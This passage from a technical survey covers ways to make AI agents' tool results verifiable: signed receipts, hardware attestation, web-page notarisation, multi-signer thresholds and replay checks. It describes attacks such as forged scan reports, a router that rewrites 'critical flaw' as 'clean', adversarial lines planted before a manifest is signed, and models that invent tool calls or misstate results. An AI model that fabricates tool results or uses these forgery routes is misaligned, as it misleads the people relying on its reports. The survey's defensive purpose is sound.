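| Package name and version (the input) | Present a harmless package's clean report as a report on the flawed one |
| Hash of the package file (the subject) | Have the scanner examine a harmless file, then supply a different file under the same name |
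| Time | Present Monday's report as Thursday's |
| Scanner's name and type of record | Pass off "clean" from another tool that uses the same key as a security verdict |
| Request identifier | Answer several requests with one report |

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes mistakes of this kind in a protocol for messages between agents. Agents choose the identifiers of their own calls, so under an early draft a hostile agent could ask to read a file, name that call "refund-81-approved", get a person to approve it, and then cite the approval as permission for a refund. The approval was genuine, but the evidence did not include what the person had approved. The protocol now requires three linked records: the approval, the request that the person answered and the decision about the underlying call. In later testing, a receiver still accepted approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one.

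A signed value must also have a single meaning. In one of Ghosh's tests, an agent fetched a page from the address 0127.0.0.1. The computer ignored the leading zero and connected to 127.0.0.1, but under the protocol's rules the first number was octal, which made the address 87.0.0.1. The agent could therefore prove that it had reached an address it never contacted. Under the revised rules, a claim is unproven when common programs interpret the address differently.

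A tool's name may not identify what the tool does, because the supplier can change the tool's description. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) presents a prototype in which a gateway signs a credential for each tool. The credential covers the tool's name, a hash of its description, the version of the tool catalogue and an expiry date. The gateway rejects a call if the credential has expired or does not match.

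### Why an encrypted connection leaves no signed page

When an agent opens a web page over HTTPS, the server uses its private key at the start of the connection to prove its identity. The two sides then agree on shared secret keys, which they use to encrypt the page and detect changes to it. The agent can be confident that the page came from that server, but it cannot prove this to anyone else, because it holds the same secret keys as the server and could have produced a false page that passes the same checks. Message authentication codes have the same limitation.

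The protection also stops at each end of the connection. An agent that later reads a saved copy of the page has only a text file. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about agents that run as separate services. An encrypted connection in which both sides prove their identity protects a message between two services, but a signature can still be checked after the message has passed through relays, queues and logs.

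The HTTP Message Signatures standard describes how a web server could sign each page separately, but the server's owner has to choose to do it. The next section covers ways to notarise a page that the server has not signed.

### Who holds the key

Whoever holds a signing key can sign a false record, so the choice of signer largely determines which false records a receipt can expose. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) gives the key to the agent's runtime, the software that runs its tools. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) gives a separate key to each service that receives the agent's calls. Ghosh uses a separate signing service that the agent cannot control. In *AEX* (Guan, 2026), the model provider signs, as does any trusted intermediary that rewrites a request or an answer.

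| Design | Liar it catches | Liar it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Basu: runtime signs | A model that invents a tool call or misstates a result | A tool that returns false results, or an operator who controls the runtime |
| Figuera: service signs | An agent or operator who falsifies the record of a call | The service itself |
| Ghosh: separate signer and gateway | An agent that lies to another agent about what it did | The signer, or the gateway that runs the tools |
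| Guan: provider and intermediaries sign | An untrusted intermediary that alters a request or an answer | The provider, or a trusted intermediary |

None of the four catches a scanner that reports "clean" for a package it knows to be flawed.

### Receipts from the agent's runtime

In Basu's design, the runtime creates a receipt for every tool call it runs. Each receipt contains a unique identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and the raw output, the number of results, some facts copied from the output (such as names and prices), the time, the duration and an HMAC tag. The model receives the output and the receipt's identifier, but not the HMAC key.

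When the model answers, it labels each claim with its source and cites a receipt. Other software then compares the claims with the receipts and flags mismatches, such as an answer that mentions five emails when the receipt records three. If the answer cites a receipt that does not exist, the model made up the tool call.

Basu tested this on 1,800 scripted scenarios, 1,200 of which contained one of six kinds of inserted error. The system detected 94.2% of references to tool calls that never took place, compared with 65% for a trained classifier and 38% for asking the model the same question twice. The system also caught 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing, and wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free scenarios.

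Checking whether a receipt exists should catch every invented call, so the 5.8% that were missed probably came from trouble linking claims to receipts. The overall detection rate of 91% also looks too high, because the six kinds of error were equally common and their individual detection rates average 87%.

The tag has a gap of the kind described above. Basu describes it as covering the number of results, but the printed formula includes only the identifier, tool name, two hashes and time. Under that formula, someone who could edit stored receipts could change a count from three to five, or alter the copied facts, without invalidating the tag. The software compares the model's claims with these values. A checker that kept the raw output could still detect the change, because the tag covers the output's hash.

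These receipts should also expose the dishonest router described earlier, which changes "critical flaw" to "clean" after the runtime has received the genuine report. The model would report a clean scan, which would not match the receipt. The six kinds of error tested do not include this case.

The runtime's operator holds the key and can write any receipt, so these receipts are of little use to an outsider who distrusts the operator. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) addresses a narrower version of the problem, malicious code inside the agent's process, by moving the key to a separate program between the agent and its tools. That program records whether each call ran and whether it succeeded, so an agent cannot cite a failed call as a success.

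Maxwell's system was much more accurate at verifying signed receipts than at matching a model's prose to them. All 40 receipts from a test with deliberate faults verified correctly. In 60 live test cases, the system flagged 25 of 26 unsupported answers but also 13 of 34 sound ones. Maxwell also excludes from scope tool servers that report success but give false accounts of what they did.

### Receipts from the service

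Figuera objects that an agent's logs usually come from the agent or its operator, the parties whose conduct is in question. He proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives a call writes the receipt. The receipt records an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the input and output, whether the call succeeded, and the time. The service encrypts these values so that only the agent's owner can read them, signs the result and submits it to a public log.

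An agent or operator with full control of its own records still cannot forge such a receipt without the service's key. A dishonest service can put any time in a receipt, so Figuera uses the time the public log added the receipt to decide whether the receipt predates the withdrawal of a compromised key.

This arrangement is more useful to an owner investigating afterwards than to an agent deciding what to believe. The agent cannot decrypt the receipt, and the service may submit it to the log after returning the result. The receipt also contains only a hash of the output, so an owner needs a copy of the scanner's report to learn its contents. To help the agent with Thursday's installation decision, the scanner would have to return a signed report directly to the agent's software.

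A service that lies, or works with the operator, can sign a false receipt or re-sign an old event as new. Figuera suggests looking for receipts from every service involved in an action, since a false receipt may have no matching ones from the other services. If the agent never calls a participating service, there is no receipt.

The main obstacle to adopting receipts is that services have no reason to issue them, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero. The overhead is small. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, and each was under half a kilobyte.

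Figuera also scores seven other receipt systems and finds none in which the receiving service signs. The score for one of them, Signet, is doubtful, because the same paper describes its tool server as signing responses with its own key. In most of the others, the signing key is held by the agent's platform or by a gateway that its operator runs.

### A signer for hostile agents

Ghosh assumes that an adversary fully controls the agent sending a message. That agent can invent results, give its calls misleading names and choose which evidence to include. A signature made with the agent's own key doesn't prevent this, because the agent can sign false results too.

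The agent holds no signing key. A separate service, the signer, records each tool call in a Merkle log that the agent cannot write to. For important calls, a gateway runs the tool and reports the result directly to the signer. When the agent makes a claim to another agent, it attaches the relevant log records, and the signer signs the whole message. The receiver treats the claim as proven only if something other than the agent supplied the decisive record. For example, a claim that software tests passed is unproven if the agent ran the tests and reported the result itself, but it can be proven if the gateway ran them.

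The benchmark contains 926 messages, mostly built from real test runs, web requests, file changes and human approvals. PCM accepted 10 of the 712 messages that were lies, rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. All 10 accepted lies cited real evidence that later events had invalidated, such as a test that passed before the code changed.

Ghosh also modelled what six existing protocols allow a receiver to check. The modelled protocols accepted between 504 and 712 of the lies, with HTTP Message Signatures plus replay protection accepting 682. The comparison favours PCM somewhat, because Ghosh chose the lies and the existing protocols were not designed to carry evidence about tests or files. It is still good evidence that identifying the sender does little to establish whether a message is true.

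PCM accepted 69 of 83 honest messages, marked 12 as unproven because they omitted a required link between the approval and the request, and rejected two. In those two cases, the agent had reached a website, but the site returned "not found" and the gateway recorded the call as a failure.

PCM can currently prove only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a named person approved something, that the agent reached a website, and that it wrote a particular file. It has no claim type for a scanner's verdict, and proof that an agent reached a website doesn't show that the page is accurate. The signer's key is also a single point of failure, because anyone who stole it could forge messages, permissions and log records all at once.

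### Intermediaries that sign their changes

Some intermediaries have good reasons to alter the messages they pass on. For example, a company's gateway might remove personal data from a model's answer, after which the provider's signature would no longer match. To use the gateway, a client would have to accept some answers whose signatures don't match, but if it accepted every mismatch, the signatures would be useless.

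AEX, which Guan designed for the connection between an application and a language model, requires each trusted intermediary to sign a receipt for any change it makes. The receipt contains a hash of what the intermediary received and a hash of what it passed on. The client checks that the receipts form an unbroken chain, so it can detect a change made by anyone without a trusted key.

The provider also signs a hash of the request it answered:

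request hash = SHA-256(tag ‖ canonical text of the request, binding rule and nonce)

The tag is a fixed label that prevents a signature on a request from being accepted as a signature on something else. The binding rule states which parts of the request the hash covers. It can also record that a field was absent, so an intermediary cannot add one unnoticed. The nonce makes it harder for an outsider to identify a short request by hashing likely guesses.

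This would also catch the dishonest router. If the router changed a tool result in the agent's request before forwarding it, the provider would sign a hash of the altered request, and the agent's software would detect that the hash did not match the request it had sent. This works only if the binding rule covers the conversation and the software refuses unsigned answers. Guan has tested AEX only on a prototype with simulated intermediaries.

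A trusted intermediary could still change the verdict and sign a receipt for the change. The client would learn that somebody had altered the text, but not whether the change was justified. AEX also does not check tool results. If the agent had already received a forged scan report, the provider's signature would cover it as part of the request.

### Content corrupted before signing

A signature covers whatever the signer received, even if it is false, which is why signed memory failed against an authorised writer. Chen and colleagues measured this problem in a system where several agents share a task.

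One agent, the orchestrator, reads the user's request and records each requirement as an exact quotation and a rule that a program can check. Conventional code discards any item whose quotation does not appear in the request, then signs the remaining list, called a manifest. Other agents propose settings, and a final agent combines them into a decision. The code verifies the signature and checks the decision against every rule. If the decision fails, the agents get one chance to repair it before the system stops. The main measure is the share of runs in which the system carried out a decision that broke a user requirement.

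When an intermediary altered the manifest in transit, the system violated the user's requirements in 79.2% of runs with unsigned manifests and in none with signed ones. With Qwen3-8B, the full scheme cut the violation rate from 69.4% to 9.0% across three kinds of attack that took place after signing.

Chen and colleagues then attacked at an earlier stage, adding one adversarial line before the orchestrator's list was signed. They also tested a gate that examines the manifest before it is signed.

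| Model | Violations without the added line | Violations with it | Harmless requests refused by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% | 45.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% | 11.1% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% | 22.2% |

In every violation under this attack, the manifest was already corrupt when the code signed it. The same was true in a smaller test of a fourth model, GPT-5.6-luna. The signatures were valid, and the final check could not catch the violations because it compared the decision with the corrupted rules.

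The gate blocked all the violations caused by the added line, mostly by detecting that the manifest was incomplete. But its word lists came from the same fixed templates as the attacks, so it would probably do worse against new wording. It also refused many harmless requests, though the share of tasks completed correctly fell by much less, 8.3 percentage points for Qwen3-8B and zero for gemma-4-12b, probably because the system would have failed on many of the refused requests anyway.

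The tasks were synthetic and the models small, so the percentages may not carry over to stronger models, but the underlying limit does not depend on the model. When the experimenters supplied a correct manifest for Qwen3-8B, there were no violations, so the remaining weakness was in how the orchestrator had extracted the requirements.

The likelihood ratios from earlier in the report show roughly how much a signature on a scan report can help. Suppose an adversary controls the channel with probability 0.1 and, independently, controls what the scanner examines with probability 0.02. If the adversary controls either one, the agent receives a clean report. Without a signature, one clean report has a ratio of 5.9, and the combined ratio of any number of reports cannot exceed 8.5. A signature that eliminates forgery on the channel raises the ratio for one report to 13.8 and the limit to 50. It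 cannot restore the original ratio of 19, because the scanner also signs reports on doctored files.

The protection a signature gives also depends on which component signs. If the scanner's own code signs the verdict, an adversary has to make the scanner return a false verdict. But if a language model summarises the scan and the runtime signs the summary, an adversary might be able to falsify the summary just by planting text in the package's documentation.

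### What is deployed today

Two large model vendors, Anthropic and Google, sign some of their models' output but not tool results. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed four vendors' documentation as it stood on 22 May 2026. Anthropic signs the reasoning blocks its Claude models produce so that its servers can recognise them when an application sends them back. Google does the same for its Gemini models and also signs their requests for tool calls. Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next message if a required signature is missing. OpenAI checks that tool requests have the right structure but does not sign them, and Amazon's Bedrock service keeps audit logs but does not sign individual calls.

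Ansari rates the signing of tool calls as "currently deployable" on this basis. That rating is generous if the signatures are meant to serve as evidence, because they cover what the model wrote, whereas a forger would alter what the tool returned. They also let the vendor recognise its own output but give outsiders no way to verify it. All four vendors can attach source citations to answers based on retrieved documents, but none signs the link between the citation and the source.

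The Model Context Protocol does not appear to provide signed results either. Its revision of 28 July 2026 removes sessions, so each request has to carry its own context (*Key Changes*, 2026), including the protocol version and the client's capabilities (*Tools*, 2026). The software guide *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* also lists a place for the server's identity in the result, but without a signature, anyone who can alter the result can alter that identity.

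Two drafts propose signing MCP messages. *MCPS* (Sharif, 2026), a single-author draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force on 21 August, wraps each message in a signed envelope without changing the protocol itself. It is not an adopted standard. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025) includes message signing among the functions of a gateway. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) protects tool-call messages with HMAC tags, which add less than 0.1 milliseconds per call. Together with several other defences, the tags cut the average success rate of attacks in 847 test scenarios from 53.7% to 12.4%, but the combined figure does not show how much the tags contributed.

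Protocols between agents are at a similar stage. In Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an agent can sign the card that describes it, but Chen and colleagues found no equivalent fields to protect its messages or the files it produces. AP2, a protocol for purchases by agents, does use signed records of what a buyer authorised. Chen and colleagues cite an attack on it in which text in product descriptions led agents to fill a shopping cart with items the user had not intended, and the resulting purchase had a valid signature.

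## Attestation, web-page notarisation and multiple attesters

A valid signature on a scan report does not show which program produced the verdict. An intruder on the scanner's server could have replaced the scanner with a program that reports every package as clean and signs with the same key. Attestation can reveal such a swap. It is a signed statement by a trusted component about what software ran or what that component observed.

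### From measurement to verdict

The trusted component is often part of the processor. Intel, AMD and Arm have designed trusted execution environments (TEEs), which shield a program's memory from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and often encrypt it. The machine's owner can stop a program in a TEE but is not supposed to be able to read or change it.

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) defines common terms for checking software on a remote machine. The attester is the machine that has to show what it is running, the verifier judges what the attester sends, and the relying party acts on that judgment. In the scan example, the attester is the scanner's server and the relying party is the agent's software. The verifier can be a separate service or another part of the agent's software.

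1. The TEE hashes the scanner's code and settings as they load. The result is called a measurement.
2. The TEE signs the measurement with an attestation key that other software on the machine cannot read.
3. The verifier checks the signature, using a certificate in which the processor's manufacturer vouches for the key.
4. The verifier compares the measurement with reference values, such as the hashes of approved versions of the scanner. It also applies its own policy, which might reject outdated firmware.
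5. The verifier issues a result, and the agent's software decides whether that result is good enough for an installation decision.

The verifier's result can reach the agent in two ways. In the "passport" model, the scanner's server obtains the result and shows it to anyone who asks. In the "background-check" model, the agent's software receives the signed measurement and sends it to the verifier, which returns the result.

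These steps establish what software is running but do not connect it to a particular report. To make that connection, the scanner commonly creates a signing key inside the TEE, and the TEE includes the public key in the signed measurement. A report that verifies under this key must have come from the measured program. An adversary could still replay an old measurement, which the next section covers.

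### What a good verdict leaves open

If every check succeeds, the report came from an unmodified copy of a known scanner running on a genuine processor. The scanner may still have examined a doctored package, or used an outdated list of flaws that it downloaded after the TEE measured the scanner. Its code may also contain a bug, which every genuine copy will share.

A dishonest supplier could even publish the hash of a scanner that deliberately passes one flawed package, and the measurement would still match. A reference value is therefore only as trustworthy as the review of the program it identifies. Outsiders can do that review only if they can inspect the source code and confirm that it compiles to the measured program.

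Likelihood ratios show roughly how much attestation adds. Suppose an adversary controls what the scanner examines with probability 0.02, as in the earlier example, and has independently replaced the scanner's program with probability 0.03. With a signature alone, one clean report has a likelihood ratio of 9.8, and the combined ratio cannot exceed 20 however many clean reports there are. Attestation that rules out the replacement raises the ratio for one report to 13.8 and the limit to 50.

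Attacks on the hardware can also defeat attestation. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) discusses two disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which the attacker inserts a device between a server's memory module and its slot. Current TEEs always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, and both attacks exploit this. On machines with Intel's SGX or TDX, an attacker can extract the attestation key and sign measurements of programs that never ran.

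A full repair needs new processors, so Sakurai proposes checking who looks after the machine. An organisation such as a cloud provider signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns. The verifier then checks that the identifier in the attestation matches one of these certificates. An attacker with a stolen key from a different machine fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to its own processor. The check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel systems. It does not protect against an insider at the data centre or someone who tampered with the machine before delivery.

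### Notarising an unsigned web page

Most websites will never run their servers in a TEE for other people's agents, and few sign their pages. Notarisation is useful when a search tool, a sub-agent or another company's agent fetched the page over HTTPS, because whoever opened the connection has the keys to fake the page's contents.

Suppose a search tool has to prove what a news site sent it. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) makes this possible by withholding part of the keys from the party that fetches the page, in this case the tool.

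1. The search tool and a notary open the connection together. They use two-party computation, a technique that lets two parties calculate a result without revealing their secret inputs to each other. Each ends up with only a share of the connection's keys, while the news site sees an ordinary visitor.
2. They jointly prepare the encrypted request, and the search tool sends it.
3. The search tool receives the encrypted page and commits to it, which means that it can no longer substitute another. It could not have forged the page by this point because it lacked the notary's share.
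4. The notary releases what the search tool needs to check and read the page.

In DECO, the party that wants the proof acts as the notary. TLSNotary, an open-source project, also lets an independent notary take that role and sign the commitment. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) explains that this notary never sees the page's text, and that the search tool can later choose to reveal only parts of it.

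Selective disclosure lets a dishonest tool quote a page out of context. A page might list one package as "clean" and another as "critical flaw", and the tool could reveal only the word "clean". Zhang, Maram and colleagues therefore require proof of where the revealed text appears in the page's structure. An agent reading public pages can avoid the problem by requiring the whole page.

Notarisation would expose an invented article attributed to a real newspaper, like those in AIM Intelligence's demonstration. It would not flag Germain's page on hot dogs, because his own website sent it.

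### Cost and collusion

Joint computation is slow. In 2019, DECO needed 2.85 seconds to open a connection and 2.52 seconds for a query, plus 3 to 13 seconds for proofs that kept parts of the data secret. TLSNotary's *alpha.14 Performance Improvements* (2026) reports run times of 14.9 seconds over a cable connection and 4.0 seconds over fibre.

TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster alternative to joint computation, in which the notary relays the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy. The search tool then holds the complete keys, so it could forge a page if it also managed to insert its own traffic between the notary and the website. TLSNotary (2026) reports that this mode is about ten times as fast on real connections, but recommends joint computation when the party supplying the proof may be hostile or the stakes are high.

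A third design runs the program that fetches the page inside a TEE, which attests to what the program received. Companies sell all three designs as "zkTLS", although *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the TEE versions use no zero-knowledge ("zk") proofs.

If the search tool and the notary collude, together they hold all the keys and can notarise a page that the website never sent. Someone who steals the notary's signing key can do the same. An agent's software can act as the notary itself instead of relying on an outside one, but it must then take part during the fetch, and its record will not serve as proof to anyone else. Running the notary in a TEE or dividing its work among several organisations also reduces the risk.

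### Notarised pages in agent systems

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, tested notarisation with language models. They assume that the company hosting an agent is dishonest and might alter what the model or its tools return, so each call to an outside service comes with a proof. The table gives the average time for one exchange with a model.

| Model | Direct | TEE proxy | Notarised, 1st message | Notarised, 32nd message |
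|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 7.3 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 6.6 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6 s | 4.7 s | 5.3 s | 8.9 s |
| Ministral 3B | 0.8 s | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 5.9 s |
| Ministral 8B | 0.9 s | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | 6.0 s |

Notarised calls slow down over a session because each one resends the growing conversation. Grigor and colleagues say that a notarised call typically takes less than three times as long as a direct one, but calls to four of the five models exceeded that by the 32nd message. The public notary they used also limited incoming data to 16 kilobytes per session, and their own limited it to 64, so many web pages are too large for either.

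They also built a trading agent that used both methods. It fetched public market prices through a TEE proxy, which is fast but exposes the traffic to the proxy in plain text. It notarised its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 because those calls carried a secret access key. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds with notarisation and 4.2 seconds through the proxy. The proofs do not show when a call took place, and the host can still choose which results to reveal.

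Other agent designs use web proofs. In *πCreds* (2026), one TEE both fetches a page and runs a model on it, so a single attestation covers the page and the model's reading of it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) has the agent record its own encrypted connection and prove in zero knowledge that certain data appeared in the response. This proof is convincing only if the agent can't use its own keys to invent the response. In DECO, shared keys prevent this. *TrustedARI* (2026) finds that existing notaries and proxies are poorly suited to services that route agents' requests, partly because those services need to add to a request and bill for it without reading its contents.

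Web-page notarisation is not yet mature. PSE, the Ethereum research group that develops TLSNotary, scheduled a production-ready version for the second half of 2026 and paused work on support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the encryption protocol behind HTTPS.

### Evidence that passes through several operators

A notarised page records one exchange with one server. Agents also delegate work to agents that other companies run, and a relying party may want to know who produced the final answer and who asked for it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes separate records for these two facts.

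Suppose company A's agent asks company B's agent to scan a package. The software that runs B's agent signs a hash of the report it releases, much like the receipts described earlier. The agent never holds the signing key. A second record links the report to A's request, and Liu and Yu compare several ways to build this record.

In the simplest version, B signs a record containing a hash of A's record, which makes any later edit to the chain detectable. But a thief who steals B's key can write a new record claiming that A ordered the work, because A's record is visible and A never has to agree. In the co-signed version, both companies sign the link, including the hash of the report, so the thief also needs A's key.

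In a live test with 30 tasks, every genuine co-signed chain passed, and the verifier rejected a false link made with B's key alone. Tasks averaged 813 milliseconds with co-signing and 771 without any records. The simpler chain averaged 826 milliseconds even though it does less work, so differences this small are probably mostly noise. A must be online to sign, and the delegation fails if A does not respond.

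The scheme relies on each company's software to sign what it actually released, and on a registry to admit only legitimate companies. A and B can fabricate a link if they collude, and so can a thief who has both keys. A's signature doesn't mean A checked the scan, so a false report can still have valid provenance.

*Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) covers what happens inside one operator's system. (It is unrelated to the memory ledger with a similar name.) A signed contract states what an agent may do. A gateway allows or denies each action, and only a component called the effector holds the credentials to carry it out. A recorder must seal a log entry before the effector makes any lasting change. A validator then checks the log against five rules, and the system issues a certificate if all of them hold.

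Rhodes and Kang prove a limit on the chance that an adversary gets a false execution past the validator:

P(success) ≤ negligible term + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The negligible term is the chance of breaking the signatures or hashes. The other terms are the chances that an action escaped the log, that a step used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock ran backwards. These three depend on the installation, and the proof does not give their values. If there is a 1% chance that someone has leaked the effector's credentials, the guarantee can be no better than 99%, however strong the cryptography. The proof also assumes that the gateway and recorder are sound.

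The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution and rejected every altered log in its tests, as its rules require. The validator can also replay an execution from saved inputs to check that the result is the same. If one of those inputs was a false scan report, the replay will reproduce the error.

The proof covers a system with one logical gateway, and Rhodes and Kang leave systems with several gateways to future work. When work crosses companies, each company could in principle certify its own part and join the parts with Liu and Yu's co-signed links, but neither paper tests this combination.

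### Requiring several attesters to agree

Each of these schemes fails if a particular party is compromised, whether a notary, a manufacturer or a recorder. An agent can depend less on any one party by asking several to attest to the same claim. Alqithami counts an item as valid if at least k of K recognised validators have signed it together with its context, with multiple signatures from one validator counted once.

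Theorem 21 assumes that an adversary compromises each validator independently with probability p, and that uncompromised validators never sign the false claim. The chance that the adversary can collect enough signatures is then at most

Σ (from j = k to K) C(K, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʲ

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose j validators from K. With five validators, three required signatures and p = 0.1, the terms for three, four and five compromised validators are

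10 × 0.001 × 0.81 + 5 × 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.00001 = 0.00856

The adversary therefore succeeds less than 0.9% of the time, compared with 10% against a single validator.

Raising the threshold makes it harder for compromised validators to get a false report accepted, but easier for them to block a true one by refusing to sign it. The same arithmetic gives the chance of each attack with five validators.

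| Signatures required | Adversary can authorise a false report | Adversary can block a true report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Three is the balanced choice if both errors are equally bad. An agent that can safely postpone an installation might prefer four.

Software outside the model has to do the counting, as with any signature check. It also needs a controlled list of validators, because otherwise one adversary could register five identities.

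### When attesters fail together

The 0.9% figure depends heavily on the validators being compromised independently. If one break-in compromises all five, the adversary's chance of collecting three signatures is back to 10%. The five validators then count as one, like reports sent through a single channel.

Honest validators can also make the same mistake. Suppose five scanners take their list of flaws from one database, and there is a 0.02 probability that an adversary has corrupted it. If it is corrupted, all five will sign a clean report for the flawed package, even if they are honest. The chance of a false report passing becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00856, or about 2.8%, more than three times the theorem's 0.856%. Adding scanners that use the same database cannot bring it below 2%. Alqithami explicitly excludes shared sources and deceived validators from the theorem. The earlier simulation,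 in which one error flipped five labels, shows the same weakness.

Using five independent notaries can make it very unlikely that someone forged a web page, but if the website really published a false statement, all five will correctly confirm that it did.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) separates agreement from truth in a similar way. In the problem, a commander sends an order to several lieutenants. The commander and any of the lieutenants may be traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the commander's order.

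With unsigned messages, the loyal generals can agree on an order only if more than two-thirds of all the generals are loyal. If there are three generals, one traitor can prevent agreement. A lieutenant who receives "attack" from the commander, but hears from the other lieutenant that the order was "retreat", cannot tell which of them is lying. With unforgeable signatures, the loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors. A lieutenant can no longer misreport a signed order, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs two different orders by comparing them.

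Agents could use the same method to catch a scanner that sends "clean" to one agent and "critical flaw" to another. If they forward the signed reports to each other, they will find the contradiction. But a scanner that sends the same false report to everyone satisfies both the generals' conditions, and the agents will agree on a false result. Theorem 21 reaches a conclusion about truth only because it assumes that honest validators never sign false claims.

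Lamport, Shostak and Pease recognised this limit in computer systems. Their method can make every working processor use the same input, but it cannot correct a faulty sensor. They therefore recommended using several devices for each important input, such as several radars in a missile defence system.

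## Replayed evidence and freshness checks

Suppose five honest scanners each sign a clean report on Monday. On Thursday, after researchers disclose a flaw, all five signatures are still valid, because a signature depends only on the text and the key, and neither has changed. An adversary who saved the reports can resend them, and the signature check will still pass, even with more signers or keys kept in safer hardware.

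An adversary can misuse Monday's clean scan report in three ways. They can present it on Thursday, when it is too old, or within the hour as a report on a different package. If the agent's policy requires two clean scans, they can also submit the same report twice, and an agent that counts both copies will be far too confident that the package is clean.

These are separate problems. The report about the wrong package is only an hour old, and the report delivered twice is recent and about the right package.

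### What each check requires

| Check | What the verifier must store or trust | Stops old reports? | Stops reports from another case? | Stops repeated use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp and window | The issuer's clock and its own | Yes, outside the window | No | Only outside the window |
| Comparison with the request | Its own request | No | Yes | No |
| Nonce | The nonce, until an answer arrives; a live connection to the issuer | Yes | Only if the issuer also signs the subject | Yes, if each nonce works once |
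| Counter | The highest number accepted so far | Only after a newer report has arrived | No | Yes |
| List of used items | Each accepted item, until it expires | No | No | Yes |
| Expiry date | The issuer's forecast and its own clock | Yes, after the date | No | Only after the date |
| Revocation | Contact with the issuer or a current list | Yes, once the notice arrives | No | No |

Checking a timestamp takes the least work because the verifier doesn't have to keep a record of earlier evidence or contact the issuer, but it does require a reliable clock. If an adversary can set the agent's clock back to Monday, the agent will accept Monday's report as fresh.

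A nonce removes the dependence on clocks, but the scanner has to be online to sign an answer, so nonces cannot be used for documents signed in advance. A nonce also proves only when the scanner signed the result, not when it ran the scan. A scanner that caches its verdicts could attach Thursday's nonce to Monday's result, so the signed text should also include the time of the scan.

The scanner can number its reports with a counter, so that an agent that has accepted report 42 rejects report 41. This check fails if the agent has no history or if an adversary has restored its memory from an old backup. According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), when an agent, its operator and an automated program send transactions from one account with a shared counter, they can also accidentally pick the same number, and an attacker can make such collisions worse. The paper recommends that a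 single component hand out the numbers.

An expiry date and a window both limit how long evidence is accepted, but the issuer chooses the date and the verifier chooses the window. Revocation handles changes that the issuer did not foresee. If the scanner's operator learns of the flaw on Tuesday, it can withdraw Monday's report immediately, but this only works if the notice reaches the agent. Certificate authorities announce revoked web certificates through published lists and online status services, and an adversary may be able to block either.

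*Vouchsafe* (Kuri, 2025) proposes a system that needs no online service, which makes it useful in a disaster zone with no network. Each revocation is a signed statement, and the verifier decides using only the statements it already holds. An adversary who keeps a revocation from reaching the verifier can therefore keep a revoked report in force. An expiry date on the report limits how long this can last.

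Some systems do not use exact matching to detect replays. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), for example, has no nonce-based replay protection and relies on time checks and on detecting repeated patterns in an agent's requests. Pattern detection can catch near-copies that exact matching would miss, but it has to distinguish attacks from legitimate repeated requests.

### What the freshness condition guarantees

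Alqithami's freshness condition, introduced earlier, accepts an item τ at time t if

0 ≤ t − Time(τ) ≤ Δ

Theorem 20 assumes that every accepted item must be valid, fresh and matched to its context, and that replay cannot change an item's authenticated time of issue. Under these assumptions, an item issued at time r can be used only from r to r + Δ. If all available items were issued by time s and no newer ones arrive, replay alone cannot trigger an evidence-based update after s + Δ.

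Suppose Δ is one day and the scanner issued its report at nine on Monday morning. Every copy of the report passes the freshness check until nine on Tuesday morning, after which no copy will change the agent's recorded belief. The theorem doesn't limit repeated use within the window, so the router still needs one of the remedies for double counting described earlier. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* illustrates one of them with a trading position, where "set position to X" is safe to repeat but "increase by X" is not.

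Expiry also does not undo a belief that the agent has already formed from the report. An agent that accepted the report on Monday and concluded that the package was safe will still lean towards "safe" on Thursday, because the router's fallback keeps the leading hypothesis in place. The execution ledger described earlier has a similar weakness, since its entries do not expire by default. A designer who wants conclusions to lapse has to give them expiry dates too.

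### Replay in agent payments

The clearest measurements of replay come from payment protocols, where each successful replay has a monetary value. The replay usually misleads a merchant's server rather than an agent, but the server, like an agent, must judge a signed item that someone else supplied.

In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) studied x402, which Coinbase released in May 2025 to let programs pay for individual web requests. An agent asks for a resource, such as a weather report, and the server replies with a price. The agent then repeats its request with a signed payment attached. A third party called a facilitator checks the payment and submits it to a blockchain, and the server delivers the resource.

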